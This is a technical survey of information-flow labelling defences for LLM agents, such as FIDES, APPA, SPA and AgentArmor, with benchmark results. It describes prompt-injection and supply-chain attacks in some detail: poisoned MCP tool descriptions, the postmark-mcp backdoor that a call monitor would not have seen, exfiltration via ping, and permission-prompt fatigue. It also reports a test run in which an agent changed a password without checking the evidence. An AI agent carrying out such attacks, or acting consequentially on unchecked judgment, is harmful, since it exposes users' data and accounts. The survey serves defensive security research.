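SEAgent would probably miss the email version of this attack. It adds a tool to the graph only when an agent calls it, and the model can read a poisoned description without calling the tool. The graph would show a route from the user to the agent to the email tool, with no untrusted source. Ji and colleagues assume that all tools come from a trusted development kit, so they weren't trying to stop this attack. That assumption is reasonable for a phone maker that supplies every tool, but much less so for someone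 who installs MCP servers from the internet.

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported on a campaign called Deadbugz, in which attackers built on the delayed change of description. One account had proposed 23 changes to public software projects. Most would have added the attacker's MCP server to a project's configuration. None had been merged through GitHub's normal procedure when Pillar Security reviewed them, so the report documents an attempt and not a successful theft.

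### The postmark-mcp package

A theft did take place in September 2025, through a tool's code instead of its description. The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the service Postmark. It was on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Postmark had not published it and describes it as an impersonation. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, someone had copied the code from Postmark's real project and published it under the same name.

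| Date in 2025 | Version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1.0.0 | First release |
| 15 to 17 September | up to 1.0.15 | Rapid updates without the backdoor |
| 17 September | 1.0.16 | The backdoor appears |
| 17 September | 1.0.18 | Last known release, still with the backdoor |
| By 25 September | none | The package is gone from npm |

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) gives the dates of the first and last releases and of the package's disappearance. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi, Postmark and the vulnerability database entry OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) agree that 1.0.16 was the first malicious version. By these dates, the package was clean for only about two days, although Koi describes a tool that had become trusted infrastructure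 and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months.

Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package. The second figure assumes a fifth of the downloads were in active use, so it is very rough.

Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and found one notable difference in the code, a line that blind-copied ordinary emails to an outside address. The agent still supplied the same arguments, and the tool's success message still listed only the intended recipient. A monitor checking the call would have recorded a normal email to the right person. An auditor could have reconstructed every decision from that complete and consistent log without finding the theft.

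Why the label was wrong depends on how the administrator chose it. An administrator who trusted the package because of Postmark's name was mistaken from the first release, but one who had read the code of version 1.0.15 and found nothing wrong chose a correct label that the next update made outdated.

### Pinning, signing and relabelling

Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a tool. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have kept a copy without the backdoor. Invariant Labs recommends checking a pinned tool with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. The version number alone is a poor substitute. In the copy of 1.0.18 that Snyk published, one file gives the version as 1.0.14 and another as 1.0.0. Christodorescu and colleagues mention a comparable browser check, Subresource Integrity, as a precedent. It ensures that a third-party script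 hasn't changed since the website's developer approved it.

The check detects changes only in what the hash covers. A hash of the tool's description would catch a rug pull, but it would have missed the postmark-mcp backdoor, because the change was in the code. A hash of the code would have caught the backdoor, but users can make that check only when the server runs on their own machine. If the server is remote, its supplier can change the code and the user has nothing to compare. Of the 23 Deadbugz submissions, 17 were configurations for remote servers.

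Pinning a version also preserves its faults. It blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates, and anyone who pinned version 1.0.16 would have kept the backdoor. Removing the package from npm didn't stop installed copies, which keep running until somebody uninstalls them.

With signing, the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature that others can verify. If users had required a signature from Postmark, they would have rejected the impostor's package from the start. But a signature identifies only the publisher, so it does not protect against a publisher who turns malicious or a thief who has stolen the signing key. The person behind postmark-mcp could have signed both the clean and the malicious versions.

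A system can also force relabelling by withdrawing a tool's label whenever the tool's hash changes and treating the tool as unverified until a person has reviewed it. This deals with stale labels directly without making the system harder to audit, provided that the label changes only between runs and the log records who approved it and for which hash.

Reviewers have to spend time on every update, and the agent can't use the tool during each review. Judging by its version numbers, postmark-mcp had up to 18 updates in about three days. A reviewer would have had to check each of them and notice a single added line in the seventeenth release. One who read only the tool's description would have restored the old label. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools so that they can't do damage. Sandboxes are safe but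 high-maintenance, it says, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

### Asking the user instead

When a rigid label blocks too much, the usual solution is to change "deny" to "ask". The assistant then proposes the calendar entry and the user approves it, which works only if users read what they approve.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading. An Anthropic test described by the website Hyrax gives stronger evidence. Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands they faced, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

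Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read the plans but click through the individual prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it was using these results to justify a new default in which a classifier decides instead of the user. The classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline during a session doesn't depend on the classifier, and it is what one would expect if the testers were getting tired of the prompts.

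Coarse labels make this fatigue worse. If the inbox is labelled "unfiltered" and the policy is "ask", the user gets a prompt for every meeting, though nearly all are genuine. After weeks of clicking "allow", the user will probably do the same for the stranger's event.

Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide. Invariant Labs found that Cursor's confirmation dialog hid the full input to the tool, so a user approving the addition of two numbers couldn't see that the call contained an SSH key. SEAgent's prompts show the suspicious route, but the manager's meeting and the stranger's event both go from the mail tool through the assistant to the calendar. Unless the prompt also shows the event's details, the user has to guess. Choosing "always allow" after the tenth genuine meeting would let the stranger's event through as well.

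*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this principle the "human weak link" and argues that designers should expect users to misunderstand prompts and administrators to write policies that are too permissive. Some users turn off permission prompts altogether. Claude Code has a setting for this, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations and lists as one of two ways users avoid prompt fatigue.

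### Where rigidity does little harm

A defender of fixed labels can reply that these problems hardly arise when an agent has few tasks and tools, and both rarely change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an Android app generally serves a single purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance and present them to the user at installation, whereas an agent takes on whatever task the user types. But many companies run agents that are closer to the app, with a small and stable set of tasks.

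Fixed labels would lose little for an agent that checks a warehouse's stock every night and orders more from six approved suppliers. Its stock tool returns only numbers from the company's own database, so a single label suits all the tool's output. The agent does the same job every night, so a week of tests would reveal most false positives, and the administrator could write a narrow exception for each. If the company installs updates once a month, a reviewer can relabel the tools at the same time. Inferring labels during the run would also make the agent's decisions harder to predict.

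Fixed labels can fail even when an agent has few tools. An assistant that only reads email and fills in a calendar still has the problem of the manager and the stranger, because messages from people it should obey and people it shouldn't arrive in the same inbox. The warehouse agent would have the same problem if suppliers could add free-text notes to their price lists and the agent read them before placing an order. The operator could make fixed labels work again by removing the notes or moving them to a separate tool. That isn't possible for the email assistant, because its job is to read whatever people send.

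## Can labels change during a run by fixed rules?

One label for a whole inbox is too coarse. Propagated labels can be more precise without being estimates, because they change during the run by fixed rules. Computer security has used such rules since the 1970s, and several recent agent systems apply them to language models.

### The older rules

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's confidentiality model, developed for US military computers, forbids a program to read data above its clearance or write secret data to a less secret place. These rules give little protection if labels can change at the wrong moment. If someone relabelled a secret file "public" while a program was copying it, the copy could go anywhere. The model therefore includes a tranquility principle, under which labels do not change while in use. The strict form allows no label changes while the system is running, which is how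 SEAgent works. A weaker form allows any change that doesn't break the security policy.

Kenneth Biba's integrity model includes an optional low-water-mark rule, which lowers a program's integrity label to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. A trusted program that reads an untrusted file becomes untrusted and can no longer modify trusted files. As a result, a program can lose the access it needs to finish its work just by opening a file. Timothy Fraser, who brought the rule to Linux in 2000, called this drawback self-revocation.

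In 1976, Dorothy Denning gave such rules a general mathematical form, the lattice. In a lattice, any two labels have a "join", the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If sales staff may read one document and managers may read another, only people in both groups may read a summary of the two. A system can combine the labels in any order and get the same result.

Fixed rules can also change a user's permissions and attributes. Under the Chinese Wall rule, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989, a financial consultant may start with any bank's files but may not then open those of a competing bank. The files keep their labels, but the consultant's past access limits future access. In Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model (2004), using something can update attributes. If a customer pays to play a song ten times, an attribute that records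 the remaining plays falls by one with each play, and the system refuses the eleventh.

### How a label change can leak information

Suppose an assistant checks the legal department's folder every afternoon and posts a public update every evening. On most days the folder is empty and the assistant's label stays "public". One day the folder contains a takeover plan. The assistant reads it, its label becomes "secret", and the monitor blocks the evening's post. Anyone who knows the routine can infer from the missing update that something has happened, even though no secret text has left the company.

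A fixed label would prevent this leak. If the assistant's label were always "secret", it could never post, but a missing post would reveal nothing because the monitor would block the post every evening.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) consider non-interference, a strict standard under which secret data must make no difference to anything an outsider can observe. They argue that enforcing it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anywhere public after using any tool that might return a secret. They settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee that controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. It also does not cover leaks through timing.

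### FIDES and hidden data

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that applies propagated labels to everything it reads. When the agent combines data from several sources, the result takes the least trusted label, and only people permitted to read every source may read it. In Microsoft's example of the sales figures, Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read both, so the assistant may not send Marco a reply based on both messages without asking.

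FIDES also keeps a context label, which covers everything the planning model has read so far. Since it can't tell which parts of the context influenced a given output, it gives the whole context's label to whatever the model writes next, including tool calls. Before each call, it can check two rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context.
- Data may go only to recipients who are all permitted to read it.

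With these parts alone, the assistant would lose access to the calendar as soon as it read the newsletter. FIDES avoids this by hiding some data from the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. If a tool result would make the context label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. For example, if asked to send three emails to a colleague over Slack, it puts the variable's name in the message and FIDES fills in the text. Because the planning model never saw the untrusted text, its decision to send the text is still trusted.

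Many tasks require reading the text. FIDES gives that work to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answer in a new variable that carries the label of the text it read. An injection can still corrupt the answer, for instance by making the model return an empty summary, but it can't start a tool call.

The calendar task from the inbox example would then go as follows:

1. The planning model calls the mail tool, and FIDES hides the text of both messages in variables.
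2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and allows only "yes" or "no" as the answer.
3. The planning model reads the answer, which is "yes".
4. It has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable without seeing the details.

The third step lets a single bit of untrusted data into the context. FIDES can record the type of data in the label, so an administrator can accept an untrusted "yes" while refusing untrusted free text. The stranger could cause a false meeting but couldn't make the assistant delete the manager's mail. The event's details would still come from untrusted text, so the administrator would also have to apply the rule on permitted readers to invitations. Otherwise the quarantined model might copy private mail into an event with an outside guest.

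### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against any agent with the policy checks. With its checks switched off, FIDES still hid data in variables, but 21 attacks succeeded because the planning model can open those variables.

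Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it, so the result assumes correct labels, as in SEAgent's tests.

The share of user tasks that each agent completed without an attack shows the price:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
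| FIDES without checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, the undefended agent completed 84% of its tasks and FIDES completed 50%. The checks account for only about 11 of the 34 points lost. FIDES lost the other 23 or so as soon as the model had to work with variables, whose names it often confused. A better model should reduce that part of the loss. FIDES scored higher than the agent that hides nothing, by 8 points with GPT-4o and by 16 with the reasoning model o1.

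Other losses would remain even with a perfect model. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

In one successful but rather worrying run, the user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the trusted amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without opening the hidden description, which might have shown that the payment was harmless. FIDES allowed the change because the context was still trusted. It controls what may influence a decision but doesn't check whether the decision is sensible.

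Microsoft has since added experimental support for this design to GitHub Copilot CLI and the Microsoft Agent Framework. The Copilot CLI version doesn't yet cover all tools.

### APPA's labels and event log

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use similar labels and add a record of what the agent has done. An APPA label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people authorised to read the data and t is a trust level. To combine two labels, APPA keeps the readers who are in both sets and the lower of the two trust levels. Suppose the context has the label ({Alice, Bob}, trusted) and the agent reads a document labelled ({Alice}, suspicious):

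- Readers: {Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice} = {Alice}
- Trust: min(trusted, suspicious) = suspicious

The new label is ({Alice}, suspicious). The agent may no longer email Bob or use a tool that requires a trusted context. Reading more documents won't restore either permission, because intersecting the reader sets never adds a reader and taking the minimum trust level never raises trust. With two possible readers and two trust levels, a label can tighten at most three times before it has no readers and the lowest trust.

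APPA computes the new label before a call as well as after it. The early check matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as one in APPA's tests that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA combines the current label with the one declared for the ledger, and so blocks the call. When a tool returns its result, APPA checks the result too, in case the declaration was wrong.

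The label describes the data that the agent has read. APPA records the agent's actions in an event log, adding an entry whenever a tool reports success. A policy can allow an action only if an earlier event is in the log, or only if it is absent. For example, the agent may send contract terms only after it has recorded a legal clearance, and it may send a release announcement only once. An administrator could write the Chinese Wall rule the same way, by forbidding access to one bank's files if the log contains an entry for access to a competitor's. The log depends on the tools' reports, so if an email goes out but the connection fails before the tool confirms it, the log contains no entry and the agent could send the email again.

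An administrator doesn't have to label every tool before using APPA. Under its gradual annotation, an unlabelled tool returns data marked "unknown", which means the source still needs a label, not that the data falls between "trusted" and "suspicious". APPA records the source and lets the agent continue. When a later call depends on the missing label, a conversion routine that the administrator has registered supplies one, up to a fixed limit. If no routine applies, APPA blocks the call.

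Kravchenko and colleagues prove that gradual annotation never permits a call that complete labelling would have blocked, as long as the labelling routine never assigns too loose a label. If the routine is a classifier, that condition depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the label no longer comes from propagation alone.

### Checking the plan or the tools in advance

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) moves the check earlier. Its agent writes a complete plan for each request before it calls any tool, and a checker works out the labels at every step. If one step would break a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. For an "if" in the plan, the label of the condition applies to the actions in both branches. The verdict can't depend on what the agent later finds, so the missing evening post could not reveal the takeover plan. An auditor can also know the verdict before the agent acts.

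SPA keeps labels on stored results. If the agent saves an untrusted invoice on Monday, the account number in it is still untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay on Tuesday. *Flowsh* (2026) similarly stores a label with each file that a shell command creates or changes.

These strict label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version with several requests in a row, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Attack success rates were 0.0% and 0.2% respectively. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to legitimate plans in which an action depends on outside data.

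*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dynamic Security Control Compositor that combines the policies of all the tools a session requests. It takes the highest level of secrecy, the shortest permitted session and only those network zones that every tool allows. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the combined policy but never loosen it, so a reviewer needs to consider only the new tool.

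During the run, the session's secrecy level rises to that of the most sensitive data the agent has read. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents, looks up confidential salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The system blocks the upload and ends the session.

Schneider and colleagues checked every combination of 16 policies. The default mode, in which every tool needs clearance for the session's most secret data, blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are shares of possible combinations, not real tasks, so a company that rarely mixes secret and public tools might notice little. But the policy for sending email was incompatible with all 15 others in both modes, so an assistant under these policies could not read a file and send an email in the same session. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting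 such work into shorter chains.

### Label creep

If labels can only tighten, a long task tends to end with a label that allows almost nothing. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this label creep. In the following example, Alice's assistant may use the calendar only in a trusted context and may email only permitted readers.

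| What the assistant has just read | Context label | Calendar | Email to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | ({Alice, Bob}, trusted) | allowed | allowed |
| Bob's invitation | ({Alice, Bob}, trusted) | allowed | allowed |
| A public newsletter | ({Alice, Bob}, suspicious) | blocked | allowed |
| Alice's payslip | ({Alice}, suspicious) | blocked | blocked |

By the last row, the assistant can do little except talk to Alice. If Alice wants to send Bob a note about lunch, the label blocks it because the same model has read the newsletter and the payslip, even though the note has nothing to do with either.

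Deleting the context after each request, as SEAgent does, stops label creep but also removes information that the next request may need. Costa and colleagues describe another method, which identifies the messages that influenced the model's answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer can carry a looser label because the model didn't see the other messages when generating it.

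A company can also divide the work among several agents, so that a payslip read by one agent doesn't affect another that handles the calendar. Gregory and colleagues simulated this with random tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label. When four calls were sensitive and all messages went through a central agent, the share was about five percentage points higher than under an ideal arrangement in which agents exchanged only the data they needed. The share was higher because the central agent picks up every agent's labels and passes them on.

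Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also helped, but if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Even in the ideal arrangement, calls that followed sensitive data had sensitive labels. The simulation shows that rearranging agents can't eliminate the problem, since some tasks require a public or trusted action after reading secret or untrusted data. It doesn't show how much work a company would lose, because it contained no language model and counted labels instead of failed tasks.

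APPA uses temporary branches to deal with label creep. Before the agent opens an untrusted page, it can start a copy of itself that inherits the current label. The copy reads the page, takes on the stricter label and returns only an answer in a fixed format, such as a ticket number or a choice from a short list. If the administrator has decided to trust answers in that format, the main agent's label doesn't change. A malicious page can still make the copy return a wrong ticket number.

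On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios, APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs and no attack succeeded. It completed 56.5% without branches, and 35.0% without the list of remedies that APPA offers after a refusal. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the scenarios to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, so 88% probably overstates its general performance, but the drops are good evidence that an agent needs some way to recover from a refusal.

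### Planning with the labels in view

FIDES doesn't tell its planning model which policies apply, so the model may open a variable that it didn't need and lose access to a tool that it did. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia to fix this. It runs on top of FIDES and leaves the enforcement rules alone, but changes what the model knows and what it can ask for:

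- The model sees its current label and the policy for each tool.
- Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why and list the calls that it expects to make afterwards.
- It can ask the user to endorse the data, which relabels it as trusted, instead of asking for approval of each later call.

If a harmless but untrusted email contains ten tasks for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. If no consequential call will follow, the model can open the email without asking and accept the stricter label.

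Kolluri and colleagues counted how often an agent needed the user. For a fair comparison, they gave every agent the option of asking for approval. The agent without labels had to ask before every consequential call, while the others asked only when a call failed its policy check. These are the AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals in all completed tasks |
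|---|---|---|
| No labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels, nothing hidden | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Most of the reduction in approvals came from labels and hiding. Planning made a much bigger difference with the newer o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

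On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text.

On these numbers, FIDES's labels save work compared with an agent that has to ask for approval every time. FIDES completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent, which completes 84%, but a careful company wouldn't let an undefended agent make payments without asking.

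The comparison assumes that users approve every legitimate call and stop every attack. Real users are less reliable, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed. Fewer prompts might make them more attentive, but each endorsement carries more risk than an approval, which covers only one call. If Alice endorses the newsletter without noticing the white text, the hidden instructions become trusted and can influence every later call.

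Labels remain just as auditable under label-aware planning, because the model chooses only what to open, and a fixed rule still determines how the label changes.

### Why loosening is the hard part

A system can tighten a label automatically because a label that is too strict will at most block a task. If a label is too loose, the system can release a secret or let an attacker make a payment, so loosening a label requires a justification beyond the labels themselves.

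Suppose an assistant reads 500 payslips and calculates the average salary. The combining rule allows only people who may read all 500 payslips to see the result. The company might reasonably want to publish it, but a rule that made every average public would also reveal one person's salary when the "average" came from a single payslip. Someone with authority has to decide how many payslips an average must include before it can be made public.

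Endorsement raises a similar problem, for example when a programming agent has to follow instructions on a web page to use a new service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a valid signature on the page could help justify a looser label, but still requires an authorised policy for any loosening.

Attackers will also try to trigger the loosening themselves. Robust declassification prevents this by allowing releases only from a trusted context. Microsoft applies it to messages in Teams. In a trusted context, the agent may post data to a channel even if some members don't have permission to read it. In an untrusted context, it may post only if every member has permission. Otherwise, it asks the user and names the members who don't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the same idea to endorsement, which has no effect if untrusted data triggers it. Endorsement also never makes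 secret data public.

Robust declassification stops attackers, but it doesn't stop a model from releasing data by mistake. If Priya's and Marco's messages both counted as trusted, the Teams rule would let the assistant post Priya's figures where Marco can see them. Costa and colleagues say that one can assume a release from a trusted context is intentional, but they also note that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted.

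Designers can limit the damage from an exception by making it as narrow as possible. In APPA, an authority's approval covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to a particular sender, recipient and content, and lets model-based classifiers veto or escalate a release but not grant it. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation, and they preferred to ask about each call.

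Narrow exceptions bring back some of the approval prompts that labels were supposed to avoid. They also leave a decision that no auditor can recompute. An auditor can use the combining rule to see why the payslips made Alice's label stricter, but can learn why the average salary was released only from a record of who approved it, what that person saw and what reason they gave.

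## Can a language model assign the labels?

A propagation rule can combine labels, but someone has to supply the initial ones. With five attributes for each of 80 tools, an administrator must set 400 values before the agent runs, and more whenever someone adds a tool. A language model can fill them in within minutes. If it assigns the values before deployment, a person can correct and freeze them, but values it assigns during a run take effect immediately, even if they are wrong.

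### Labelling tools before deployment

Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and human annotators independently label the 80 tools in InjecAgent, one of the benchmarks they used to test SEAgent, and compared the results. Both read what each tool does, what input it takes and what it returns, then chose a value for each of the five attributes. The prompt for o1 defined every value, urged caution in assigning "trusted" and gave sample answers that included a short explanation, so a reviewer can check the reasoning as well as the label.

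Ji and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of tools that both labellers labelled the same way, and p_e is the share they would be expected to label the same way if each had assigned values at random, using each value as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

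The sensitivity labels show why correcting for chance agreement matters. The published list has labels for 79 tools, and o1 agreed with people on the sensitivity of 73 of them, or 92.4%. But people rated 62 tools "high" and o1 rated 66 "high", so assigning labels at random in the same proportions would produce 67.4% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.924 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or about 0.77.

| Attribute | Cohen's kappa | Disagreements |
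|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.0000 | 0 of 79 |
| Action | 0.8884 | 5 of 79 |
| Sensitivity | 0.7670 | 6 of 79 |
| Privacy | 0.8723 | 5 of 79 |
| Integrity | 0.9217 | 3 of 79 |
| Overall | 0.9456 | 19 of 395 |

The overall kappa is higher than four of the five values above it because it is calculated from all 395 labels pooled into one list, not by averaging the five values, which would give 0.89. Chance agreement in the pooled list is only about 12%, since a random pairing would often compare values from different attributes, such as "external" and "high".

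### Which disagreements matter

In four of the 19 disagreements, o1 assigned "write" where people assigned "execute", and SEAgent's test policies treat those two values alike. In 12 others, o1 assigned the stricter value, which might block a harmless task but wouldn't let an attack through. In the remaining three, o1 assigned a looser value, and two of those were for the same tool.

That tool, WebBrowserNavigateTo, opens a web address. People labelled it an "execute" operation of moderate sensitivity, and Ji and colleagues note that it could help a phishing attack. o1 labelled it a "read" operation of low sensitivity. Three of SEAgent's four test policies protect only tools above low sensitivity, and the fourth concerns email. So with o1's label, an instruction hidden in a message could make the agent open any address the attacker chose. The address could also carry stolen data, as the ping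 command did in the attack on Claude Code.

High average agreement hides a case like this. Correcting both of the browser tool's labels would close the most dangerous gap in the list, but it would raise raw agreement only from 95.2% to 95.7%. A reviewer who checked eight of the 79 tools at random would also have a 90% chance of missing the browser tool. It makes more sense to start with the labels that switch protection off. o1 rated eight tools "low" in sensitivity, the same number as in the random check, and the browser tool is one of them.

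Kappa also measures agreement, not correctness. Ji and colleagues used the human label wherever it differed from o1's, but o1 may have been right about the command-line terminal. People labelled the terminal's output "general", while o1 labelled it "personal", which seems safer for a tool that can display any file on the computer. Under the human label, an agent could display a file of passwords and email it without triggering the policy on personal data.

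Ji and colleagues conclude that most of the model's labels need only human review and minor corrections. Their results support this for benchmark tools with honest descriptions. But the annotators chose their labels without seeing o1's, and a reviewer who sees the model's answer first may be more inclined to accept it.

### Labels from the tool's author

A model would work from descriptions written by the supplier of the MCP server, who can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) object that these annotations are minimal and optional, and that MCP advises treating tools as untrusted anyway. An access rule can't depend on a label that may be missing or false. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could have annotated the package however they liked and left the annotation unchanged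 when they added the backdoor.

Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every server to provide structured labels stating what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A label could also have the value "unsure". A rule might block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and prompt the user when a field's label for personal information is "unsure". Allowing "unsure" is better than forcing a guess, because the uncertainty is then available to the policy and recorded in the log.

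Their example is an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to a colleague. A second model that checks outgoing mail might catch this, but only if it classifies the appointment as sensitive from the event's title. Doshi and colleagues instead make all details of an event private to its attendees. This rule can be applied without judging the title, but it also withholds harmless details unless the user agrees to share them.

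They tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that break a rule. Without the policies, Alloy quickly found a way for private data to leave by email. With them, it found none within the limits of the search, and the assistant could still reschedule an event and notify people. The test assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't show what happens if a server supplies false ones.

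Doshi and colleagues expect companies to be able to trust the labels on their own tools. For other tools, they suggest accepting only trusted vendors or requiring certification, and they hope that software will eventually check some labels against a tool's code. Until then, a company could have a language model draft labels for a tool and compare them with the supplier's. A mismatch would be a good reason for a person to check the tool, but agreement would be weak evidence that the labels are correct if both sets came from the same dishonest description.

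### Labelling unknown tools and data during the run

A person can't review a tool in advance if the agent first encounters it during a task. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels such tools automatically. The system keeps a registry of tools and data, each rated low, medium or high for confidentiality and for integrity. Developers can fill in entries by hand, and an automatic labeller can draft others before deployment.

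At run time, AgentArmor looks for new tools in the agent's system prompt. A language model reads each new tool's description and writes a registry entry, and the system also checks the description for injected instructions. Another scan checks tool results for sensitive information. Nobody has to approve these labels before they take effect.

AgentArmor gives data and tool results low integrity by default. Its rules for offline labelling assign low integrity to results from public external tools, medium to those from official external tools and high to those from trusted internal tools. A labeller that took the source from the tool's own description would be easy to mislead, because anyone can write "official" in a description. Verifying the source separately would avoid this, and the rules could then assign integrity levels without a model.

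AgentArmor also uses a language model to infer which earlier text influenced an agent's next call, and this second judgement matters at least as much as the first. It then propagates labels by fixed rules along the connections the model infers. SEAgent instead assumes that everything the agent has read may have influenced the call.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for emails from Alex, and one email contains an injected command to send Alex ten dollars. When the agent tries to make the payment, the analysing model traces both the choice of tool and the amount back to the email, so the payment call inherits the email's low integrity and AgentArmor blocks it. Had the model traced the payment to the user's request, the same rules would have given it high integrity. An auditor can recompute how the labels propagate but has to take the connections the model identified from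 the log.

Judging influence makes the system less restrictive. Wang and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare AgentArmor with other defences, including CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted text, and Progent, which has a model write rules for each task.

| Agent | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
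| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

AgentArmor lowers the task completion rate by only one percentage point, while CaMeL lowers it by 25. Wang and colleagues attribute CaMeL's lower attack rate to its stricter control over information and to AgentArmor's reliance on a language model for its analysis. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the model's reasoning and that attackers may be able to bypass it. The analysis is also slow. A run took about 21 seconds with AgentArmor, 11 with Progent and 47 with CaMeL.

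The table gives little evidence of how well a language model assigns labels, because Wang and colleagues scored the whole system and did not check the labels separately. AgentDojo also gives an agent a known set of tools for each task, so it hardly tests what happens when an unknown tool appears partway through.

Wrong labels did not cause all the failures. In one task, the user told the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely, and the attacker had put a command in the notice. AgentArmor can allow or forbid such delegation. Forbidding it stopped more attacks but also blocked legitimate tasks.

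### A verifier that can loosen labels

AgentArmor's labeller handles items that have no label yet, whereas the verifier in *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) can change an existing label. SAFEFLOW gives each piece of information and each participant, such as the user or the planning model, a single number as its level. Lower numbers mean more trusted and more sensitive. A participant may act on information at its own level. It may read less trusted information but not act on it, and it can't see information that is more sensitive than its level allows.

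These rules would stop an agent from using anything it found on an ordinary website, so the verifier can make exceptions:

- To raise the trust level of information, it checks that the content is safe, that it is relevant to the task, and that the log connects it to the task. All three conditions must hold.
- To release sensitive information to a less trusted recipient, it removes or generalises details until only the necessary part remains, and it records a justification.

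The verifier must be more trusted than whatever it relabels, and SAFEFLOW logs every change and the reasons for it. The verifier can also change a participant's level, based partly on a trust score computed from past behaviour.

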